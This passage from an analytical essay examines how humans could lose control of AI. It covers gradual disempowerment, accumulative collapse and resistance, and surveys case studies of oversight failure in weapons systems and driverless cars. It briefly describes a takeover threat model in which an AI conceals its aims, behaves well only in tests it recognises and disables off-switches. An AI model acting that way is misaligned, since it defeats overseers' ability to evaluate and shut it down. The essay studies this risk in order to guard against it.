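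Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets and set off riots. Governments cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

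In Kasirzadeh's account, no AI system takes power. As Chin and colleagues argue, people can lose control through disruption alone. Kasirzadeh's account also differs from *Gradual Disempowerment*, where human influence can shrink to almost nothing without a crash. Her account depends on the claim that slow damage can leave a society looking fairly healthy until a modest shock destroys it.

### The grazing model

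Ecologists have a standard model of this pattern, which Robert May made well known in 1977. A herd of fixed size grazes a field. Let V be the amount of vegetation, which would settle at 10 units without the herd, and let c be the most that the herd can eat in a unit of time. With the other constants set to 1, the vegetation changes at the rate

V × (1 − V/10) − c × V²/(1 + V²)

The part before the minus sign is growth, and the part after it is grazing. When plants are plentiful, the herd eats its fill. As the plants thin out, the herd keeps eating nearly as much, and once fewer than 5 units remain, the plants also grow more slowly. Grazing falls off only when the plants are so sparse that the animals can hardly find them.

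The table shows where the vegetation settles as the farmer slowly adds animals and then slowly removes them. The last column gives the share of the vegetation that a drought would have to destroy to make a healthy field collapse.

| Grazing pressure (c) | Vegetation as pressure rises | Vegetation as pressure falls again | Sudden loss that causes collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.2 | 8.2 | None short of 100% |
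| 2.0 | 7.3 | 0.7 | 73% |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 37% |
| 2.6 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 9% |
| 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Already collapsed |

Vegetation declines smoothly until the pressure c reaches about 2.60, then drops by more than 90%. Lowering c to 2.5, or even 2.0, does not restore it. The field recovers only once the farmer reduces c below about 1.79.

The last column most closely matches Kasirzadeh's claim. At a pressure of 2.0, the field survives a drought that kills two-thirds of its plants, but at 2.6 it cannot survive the loss of a tenth. The field is still half full at 2.6, so the amount of vegetation alone would give a farmer little warning. Recovery speed is a better warning sign, because the field takes about twelve times as long to recover from a small disturbance at 2.6 as at 2.0.

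For AI, vegetation might stand for people's ability to run their own affairs, and grazing pressure for the share of work they delegate. The feedback could come from the fact that people learn most skilled jobs from those who already do them, so the fewer experts remain, the fewer newcomers can learn. A country that later took half of the work back from AI might have nobody left to teach people how to do it.

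Nobody has fitted such a model to human control of AI. Researchers have no agreed measure of either quantity, and Kasirzadeh leaves both the thresholds and the dynamic models to later work. The equation also doesn't always produce a tipping point. If the field could hold only 5 units of vegetation instead of 10, the vegetation would decline smoothly as the pressure rose and recover along the same path as the pressure fell. Nobody knows whether a society would behave like the larger field or the smaller one.

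### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios leave out people's reactions. He argues that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

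He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies, so he thinks a uniform global decline is unlikely. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before any very powerful system exists.

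Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest or revolution suddenly interrupts them. Such an uprising might stop AI development, or a government might suppress the uprising and entrench the new order for decades.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes a society whose capacity to correct itself weakens over time. Kulveit and colleagues explain why people would not notice and coordinate: companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, while AI policing could stop protests before they spread. But neither paper estimates how strong resistance would be, so Jedlička is right to doubt that the decline would be smooth.

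Resistance does not rule out a collapse either. In the grazing model, the plants keep growing, but the field still collapses once grazing outpaces growth. The outcome depends on how strong the resistance is and when it comes. If institutions listen to people because they need their work, a strike loses nearly all its power once people no longer do most of the work. The Luddites are a discouraging precedent. Jedlička himself notes that their direct impact was brief, even though employers still needed workers at the time. Later trade unions won much more, but by withholding labour that nobody could replace.

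### What to look for and which safeguards would fail

The four accounts predict different early signs, and a safeguard that works against one may do nothing against another.

| Account | What we should see first | Safeguards that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Work earns a shrinking share of income, and AI makes more decisions in companies and governments | Tests of individual AI systems; off-switches that cost too much to use |
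| Concealed aims | AI abilities rise quickly, especially in AI research, while conduct in recognisable tests stays good | Tests that a system can recognise; off-switches that it can disable |
| Accumulative collapse | Disruptions become more frequent, and society recovers from each more slowly | Controls that cover only the most powerful systems |
| Social conflict | Strikes, sabotage and political movements for and against AI grow | Rules that assume steady adoption and a passive public |

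Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money these systems spend without supervision. These measures would not reveal an AI system's concealed aims, since it could attempt a takeover while people still earned 60% of national income. A perfect lie detector for AI would expose a system that was planning a takeover, but it would not flag a million honest systems that had replaced most of the workforce.

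Kasirzadeh draws a similar conclusion about institutions. She proposes central control of advanced AI development, along the lines of nuclear non-proliferation, to address decisive risk. She also proposes many bodies to address accumulative risk, each watching one sector and sharing what it finds, as financial regulators do.

We could learn little from a calm period about which account is right. We should expect a thriving economy and well-behaved AI before a comfortable decline, before a takeover by a system that hides its aims, and in a future where nothing goes wrong. Even Christiano's forecast, which has a deadline, would be hard to refute. Someone might start out thinking that the risk of a takeover within three years at full speed is equally likely to be 50% or 1%. After three years at full speed without a takeover, they should still give the 50% estimate about a one-in-three chance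 of having been right.

The gradual account has no deadline, but it could still be proved wrong. If AI came to do most skilled work and people still kept their incomes and political influence for decades, then institutions would not depend on human labour in the way Kulveit and colleagues believe.

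## What autonomous weapons in service have shown

Machines that find targets, or help people find them, have been in service for about forty years, so we can check claims about weapons against past cases, which we can't do with forecasts about a whole society. The seven cases below run from an American cruiser in 1988 to a Russian drone in July 2026. For each one, we can ask what role a person had on paper, what that person could do in practice, how much time they had, what pressure they were under, and whether control was lost gradually or all at once.

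Official inquiries answer most of these questions for the two oldest incidents. The answers for the newest incidents come from a drone maker and from investigators on one side of a war, so they deserve less weight.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles and can track many targets at once. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, so the crew had to do so. A human was in the loop, since Captain Will Rogers decided to fire and one of his crew pressed the button that authorised it.

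The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the event from the ship's data tapes. The radar picked up the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's fighters also used. Seven minutes and five seconds later, Rogers decided to fire. He had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, but General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, estimated that he effectively had less than a minute to decide.

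Rogers was also commanding the Vincennes in a battle with Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had fouled, and at one point the ship made a full-rudder turn at 30 knots. He considered the boats the more immediate danger and relied on his officers to tell him about the aircraft.

Early in the flight, an operator saw an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had to move his equipment's listening range by hand to follow a plane, and he had probably left it on the airfield, where it picked up a military aircraft's code. He announced a possible F-14, and another crew member put that label on the large display in front of Captain Rogers. An officer jumped up and told Rogers the plane might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

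Rogers had considered firing when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before his decision, he heard that the aircraft was descending towards him, but the tapes show that it was climbing. When the first missile left the ship, the aircraft was at about 12,950 feet and flying at 385 knots. Crew members remembered about 7,800 feet and 445 knots. A military medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress who expect an attack reject information that does not fit.

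The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on a console directly in front of him but did not check it. He explained that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The large displays that Rogers watched could not show altitude as it changed.

Rogers therefore had authority and a trained crew, but lacked accurate information that was in his own ship's computers. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on that data. This is the opposite of automation bias, because the crew believed each other and ignored correct data from a machine. A fully automatic Aegis might also have shot down the airliner. The ship's procedures labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" from the start, and software following the same rule might have fired when the plane ignored repeated warnings.

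The senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have determined the decision to fire, since the plane was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, tracked the same aircraft and judged it harmless, although it was not flying towards his ship.

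In the Iran Airbus case, human control failed abruptly, in under four minutes, although people still made the decisions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon planned to change the Aegis displays and test operators psychologically, and it disciplined nobody.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The crew of the Vincennes trusted each other too much and didn't trust their machine enough. Fifteen years later, the Army sent crews to Iraq whom it had trained to trust the machine.

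Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator orders each launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the operator stops it. An Army psychologist writing for CNAS (2017) called it one of the first American systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat, meaning lethal force with little direct human oversight.

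During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired on a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, according to the US Army. The system had misclassified one aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

A Defense Science Board task force (2005) found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. The war in Iraq did not involve attacks on that scale. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

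A very accurate system can still be dangerous. Two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties is a rate of one in 20,500, but a crew deciding whether to trust a hostile label needs to know the share of engagements in which the label is wrong. The system engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so the label was wrong in two of 11 engagements, or 18%. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable.

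The operators had few ways to check the label. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very badly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries were also poorly connected to other radars, and the task force wrote that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

Patriot crews also had little time to decide. According to slides from a course at MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), one Iraqi missile had a flight time of three to four minutes and another had six to seven. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and that their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

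Crews also had a strong reason to let the system fire. The MIT slides compare thousands of possible deaths from a missed missile with fewer than ten from shooting down a friendly aircraft. Assuming 1,000 deaths in the first case and 10 in the second, firing leads to fewer expected deaths whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds about 1%. An operator who accepted those figures would need to be almost certain that the target was not a missile before overruling the software.

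According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills that officers needed to track aircraft "have atrophied" over 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles. The loss became visible within about a minute, when a crew had to recognise a friendly plane. This is the clearest real case here of a slow cause with a sudden effect. But the briefing attributes the decline to what the Army chose to teach, so it is only partial evidence that automation itself erodes skills.

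Automation also worked as the Army intended. Patriot stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or deaths. The task force still wanted operators to have more oversight and control, because it expected future wars to involve an even greater mix of missiles and aircraft.

### The Harpy

Patriot's crews could at least stop a launch, but nobody can approve or reject the individual targets of the Harpy, a radar-hunting drone that Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s and has sold to several countries. Before launch, its crew sets the area and the kinds of radar signal to look for, and the drone then hunts by itself for hours.

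Humans therefore exercise all their control over a Harpy before launch. The design responds to a tactic: radar crews switch off their sets to survive. An attacker benefits from a weapon that can wait for them to switch back on, and a drone can wait where a pilot would be in danger.

The Harpy has attracted less alarm than newer drones, mainly because an air-defence radar gives off a recognisable signal and remains a military object. But the Harpy detects only the radar, not its surroundings. If the enemy has parked the radar beside an apartment block, the drone cannot take that into account. Its crew would have to know about the block beforehand and keep that information current for several hours, since a mobile radar can move.

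The same company later built the Harop, which adds a camera and lets an operator choose the target and call off an attack. Autonomy can therefore decrease from one generation to the next. The company probably made this change as much for military usefulness as out of caution, because a camera also lets the weapon attack targets that give off no signal.

The public record contains no well-documented case of a Harpy hitting the wrong target, but its owners disclose very little about what it has hit, so the lack of reported errors offers little reassurance. Armies have accepted the Harpy for decades even though no human approves its individual targets, and it has not caused the controversy that the next case did.

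### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo there, reported on the previous year's retreat from Tripoli by forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said that larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions hunted down and remotely attacked the retreating troops and their convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel also said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

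News stories soon described this as the first time an autonomous drone had killed someone, but the panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anybody or identify an attack in which one chose its own target. Its sentence about programming could describe what the drones did or only what they were able to do. The panel also listed the Kargu-2 alongside other weapons without saying which weapon hit which target.

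STM, which makes the Kargu-2, has said the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. STM had an interest in saying so after the headlines, although it had also advertised the drone's autonomous abilities. The two accounts are compatible if the drone had an autonomous mode that the operators in Libya left switched off.

The case is good evidence that a weapon with such a mode had reached a battlefield by 2020, but it offers little evidence about human control because outsiders don't know who launched the drones, what the operators could see or how long they had to act.

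### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is software and cannot attack anything, but it belongs here because it reportedly selected whom to attack, the step that matters most for control.

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described the Israeli military's Lavender system in April 2024 in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. His account relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers had to approve each target. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to check that the person was a man.

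The officers also reported an error rate of about 10%, based on a manual check of several hundred names. After that check, roughly two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists widely without examining the intelligence behind each name.

If the figures are right, the software wrongly identified about 3,700 of the 37,000 people as militants. Checking a target's sex would remove the women on the list, but it would not catch the kinds of mistakes the officers mentioned, such as listing a male police officer, a militant's brother or a man with the same name as a militant.

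One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Thirty officers could have spent ten minutes on each name and finished in the same 26 days. The officers described pressure from above for more targets, which the army could have relieved by assigning more people or accepting fewer strikes. No incoming missile or similar threat limited the time for review.

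The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. In both accounts, software helps analysts and a person approves targets, so the dispute is over how much independent examination took place. Settling it would require the army's records, which outsiders have not seen. The 20-second and 10% figures rest on the accounts of a few officers, though officers who admit to their own part in such approvals have less reason to invent them.

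According to the officers, the person in the loop had authority but almost nothing else. Their control dropped when commanders decided that a sample check was good enough, rather than wearing away through habit, as it may have for reviewers of computer code. A scale that grades the autonomy of the aircraft or the bomb would show no change, because a pilot still flew the plane and an officer still signed the order.

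The United States has also used AI to help find targets. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments in Somalia. The investigation found that civilian harm increased when AI was introduced, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This does not prove that AI caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the Pentagon started Project Maven, its programme for analysing drone footage with AI.

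### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026 *New Scientist* reported that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones on Russian soldiers two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to his account, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called Terminator mode. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video.

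People chose the area and launched the drones, but could not intervene after that. The limits they set in advance were apparently loose. If the drones attacked everything they saw, they would have attacked a soldier trying to surrender, a medic or a farmer. This fails the tracking condition about as completely as a weapon can. The operators could guard against mistakes only by choosing an area that contained only legitimate targets.

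The evidence that the drones killed anyone is weak. Piloted drones later flew over the area, and their operators concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". But artillery and ordinary drones were also killing people around Chasiv Yar in 2024. With no video, even an honest witness could not be sure what had killed two soldiers found afterwards. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that weapons without a data link leave few operator logs or recordings, so attacks are hard to verify and those responsible can easily deny violations.

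Kokhanovskyy supplies this kind of technology, so a story about drones that leave everything dead is good advertising for him. But he also has a reason not to invent one, since Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the last stage of an attack. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. A Ukrainian commander says his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, which matches the Azov officer's earlier account.

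*AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), which argues for a new treaty, states as fact that at least two soldiers died, though it would be fairer to say they probably did. If the test did happen, there had already been at least one exception that the CSIS researchers did not know about when they found in March 2025 that humans still made the engagement decisions in Ukraine.

Tom's Hardware describes the mission as a one-off. One academic took the attack as a sign that armies fight better with humans in the loop. That may be right, since hitting two soldiers and a truck is an unimpressive result for ten drones, but the legal ban could equally explain why nobody reported a second test. The ban may not last, as officials at the same event indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

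In this case, people chose to give up control for the whole flight when they launched the drones, rather than losing it gradually or by accident.

### The Zaporizhzhia petrol station

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. *The New York Times* reported on 24 August that the drone responsible had chosen its final target without a human. Semafor covered the story the same day in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), and other outlets also repeated it. They all relied on the *Times* article, so their reports don't independently confirm it.

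The *Times* relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their evidence:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- About six drones flew together, and none of them transmitted a radio signal.
- Wreckage from the attack contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robotics that costs a few hundred dollars.
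- The computer's memory was unencrypted and held images of the terrain, along with code that showed what kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone. They do not show that software picked a target, because a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without a link. The Jetson Orin could also have been used only for navigation. The code is the most important evidence for the claim of autonomous targeting, but only the Ukrainian side has described it. The *Times* article shows two other drones from the attack, but not the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed parts were its own, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

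The deaths are well established, and the drone was probably autonomous in its final approach. Operators had sent it to that particular petrol station, and the software's job was apparently to find a propane tank there. The drone never reached one, because it failed to get around a building and exploded nearby.

On this account, the three people died because people sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city and it flew badly, not because a machine mistook them for a target. A pilot with a video link might have flown clear of the building, or seen people sheltering and turned away. But a pilot willing to attack a petrol station full of propane might also have carried on, and a direct hit on a tank could have killed more people.

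Castellanos-Jankiewicz uses the case to argue that the law struggles to assign blame, because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That seems to understate what they did, since they chose one station where anybody could foresee that people would be present. Blame is harder to assign when a drone searches a wide area for anything resembling a fuel tank. In Zaporizhzhia, the tracing condition looks fairly easy to meet, at least for whoever picked the station and knew how reliable the drone was.

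Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. More cases are likely. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, and a former Ukrainian defence minister has said that Ukraine is testing its own in Crimea, where nobody has reported deaths so far. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported in September that a Swedish drone had chosen and bombed a target by itself, though it relied on a map that a human had drawn. Such a map is one way to set limits in advance, but its reliability depends on what the person drawing it knows.

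### Why these cases are a poor sample

Almost all of these cases became public because something went wrong or somebody wanted publicity. A defence ministry, for example, has little reason to release videos of interceptors that missed. Two days before *New Scientist* published Kokhanovskyy's story, Ukraine's defence minister released a video of an interceptor drone shooting down a Russian attack drone. InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026) reported that the operator had picked the target with one click and the system had automated 95% of the process.

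Routine use of autonomous weapons stays secret. Ukraine has thousands of Hornet drones, but outsiders know hardly anything about what the operators of any one of them saw or whether they could have called off its attack.

Suppose an army's autonomous weapons make 1,000 attacks, and the public hears about five terrible mistakes and five successes. Half of the known attacks went wrong, but the overall rate of mistakes depends on the other 990. If they all went as intended, the rate is 0.5%. If 60 of them also hit the wrong target and nobody found out, it is 6.5%.

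The bias can therefore make these weapons look either worse or better than they are. Only the Patriot case here has a usable total to compare the failures with, and that total covers a single month.

First reports can also mislead. Crowe initially told the public that Flight 655 was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty's investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Investigators could correct him because the Vincennes had recorded all its radar data. Ten drones that send nothing back and destroy themselves on impact leave no such recordings, so the weapons under the least human control are also likely to leave the least evidence of how much control people had.

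For these reasons, the cases are better evidence of how control can fail than of how often it does. The table gives the most likely answers, assuming that reported claims are true where nobody has been able to check them.

| Case | Role on paper | What people could do in practice | Time available | Main pressure | Did control fade or fail at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | In the loop | Refuse to fire, but on false information | 3 min 40 s, with under 1 min to decide | A gun battle and fear of air attack | Failed at once |
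| Patriot, 2003 | In or on the loop, depending on mode | Stop a launch, with little to check the label against | About 1 min for the Tornado | Fear of missing a missile | Skills faded over 12 years, then control failed at once |
| Harpy, since the 1980s | Out of the loop after launch | Choose the area and radar types | Unlimited before launch, none after | Radars that switch off; danger to pilots | No documented failure |
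| Kargu-2, 2020 | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown | Probably jamming | Unknown |
| Lavender, 2023–24 | In the loop | Approve names, with almost no grounds to reject one | About 20 s by choice | Demand for more targets | Fell in one step by order, if the officers are right |
| Bakhmut test, 2024 | Out of the loop after launch | Choose the area | None after launch | Probably jamming | People gave it up on purpose |
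| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Out of the loop after launch | Choose the petrol station | None after launch | Probably jamming | People gave it up on purpose |

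## What driverless cars and software agents have shown

The best second-by-second account of a person failing to supervise a machine comes from a crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a test car hit someone. Such detailed evidence exists because a test car usually survives a collision with its logs and videos intact, while a drone that explodes on impact destroys most of the evidence.

### Six seconds in Tempe

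On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself. Uber's rules required the operator behind the wheel to watch the road, keep her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates American transport accidents.)

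| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the woman and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 seconds | Labels her a bicycle, and still predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 seconds | Sees an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
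| 1.2 seconds | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the object was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, Uber relied on the operator to step in, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began.

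The delay probably mattered. The car had about 22 metres left when the software recognised the emergency. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake there at an average of 0.92 g, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. But Uber had capped automatic braking at 0.71 g, which needs about 27 metres, and had programmed the car not to brake hard if braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

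The software relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but she was largely leaving the driving to it while she streamed a television show on a phone. She spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down towards the phone, and looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She could still respond to an alert, as she had about 19 minutes before the crash, when she took control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging.

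The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but it also blamed Uber's safety culture. Uber had recently gone from two operators per car to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera that faced the operator. Uber also had Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

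The crash took seconds, but the operator had supervised the car poorly for the whole trip. This had done no harm earlier because she seldom needed to intervene. She had completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode. In the previous 18 months, Uber's self-driving test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the Uber car. That record alone would have given a manager little reason to worry about the operators.

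### Autopilot and two million supervisors

Tesla's Autopilot gives broader evidence than one operator with a phone, who could be an exception, because it put ordinary drivers in a similar role. Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watching, which makes it level 2 on the SAE scale. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) sets aside about half of them because they had too little data, were another driver's fault or were irrelevant for another reason. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. Thirteen of the 467 were fatal.

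NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible before the crash in 109 frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten, and for less than two seconds in only eight. Five seconds is longer than most drivers in the takeover studies needed to respond. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes with braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

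These drivers had passed Tesla's checks that they were paying attention, so by the car's measurements they were nominally in control.

Tesla's design contributed to the problem by discouraging drivers from taking part in the driving. A driver who tried to adjust the steering met resistance, and the adjustment then switched the automatic steering off. Other manufacturers' systems paused when the driver steered and then resumed by themselves. In 111 of the 467 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off Tesla's automatic steering by accident while the car went on controlling its speed. Nobody was steering, probably because the driver thought the car still was. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail and found that 43 happened within five seconds of the automatic steering switching off.

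Like the weapons cases, these crashes are a poor sample, because the files leave out drivers who stepped in on time. NHTSA couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to police involve airbags. The investigation is strong evidence that level 2 supervision can fail while drivers have time to act, but it doesn't show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall.

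Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, and NHTSA soon opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes of cars that had received the fix. When NHTSA's testers covered the camera, they found no difference in when the warnings started. In March 2026 the regulator moved a separate investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system to the stage that usually comes before a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

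### Waymo's cars in a power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Its cars can send requests for help to remote staff, so the software determines when a person needs to pay attention. This spares staff hours of monitoring uneventful driving, but they may get requests from many cars at once.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a person a request for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. A surge in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the traffic jams. Waymo paused the service and had the cars pull over.

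Waymo has not published the number of requests or the length of the delays. Staff would have received about 70 requests if one crossing in 100 had produced one, and about 700 if one in ten had. Whatever their number, the requests had a common cause, which the simple queue model does not account for.

The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block roads in an earthquake, flood or fire. An analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis in San Francisco blocked each other. Staff who help one car at a time may not notice that another car has to move first.

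Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo therefore dealt with overloaded human oversight by relying on it less. That may be sensible, since the cars seem to handle unpowered traffic lights well, but an earthquake that cuts the power could also block roads and damage bridges. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

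### Whether removing the driver helped

Waymo's cars have an excellent safety record in ordinary traffic. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, which implies about three such crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, chance could have affected the result, but even allowing for that, the reduction would be at least about 85%.

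Waymo did the analysis itself, though it uses legally required crash reports and publishes the data for others to check. Another limit is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

These figures compare Waymo's cars with ordinary drivers, so they don't show whether removing the supervisor helped. That would require comparing the same cars with and without a supervisor. Uber's car and Tesla's Autopilot are poor substitutes for supervised Waymo cars, because their software was much less capable. Most of Waymo's advantage presumably comes from better software.

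Still, a supervisor could have added little safety in normal traffic. Someone at every wheel could have prevented at most those three serious crashes and about 180 others that caused an injury, and many of these were probably other drivers' fault. Assuming an average speed of 15 mph, the supervisors would have spent about 18 million hours at the wheel. After the Tempe crash, there is little reason to expect that they would have been watching at the right moment, and some would have caused crashes by grabbing the wheel when they shouldn't have.

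During the power cut, however, a person in each stationary car could have driven it away. Removing the supervisor probably made little difference to the number of ordinary crashes but made a citywide emergency worse. It also made wider failures possible, because an overloaded remote centre can affect a whole fleet within an hour, rather than the one car affected by a distracted supervisor.

### OpenAI's disclosures

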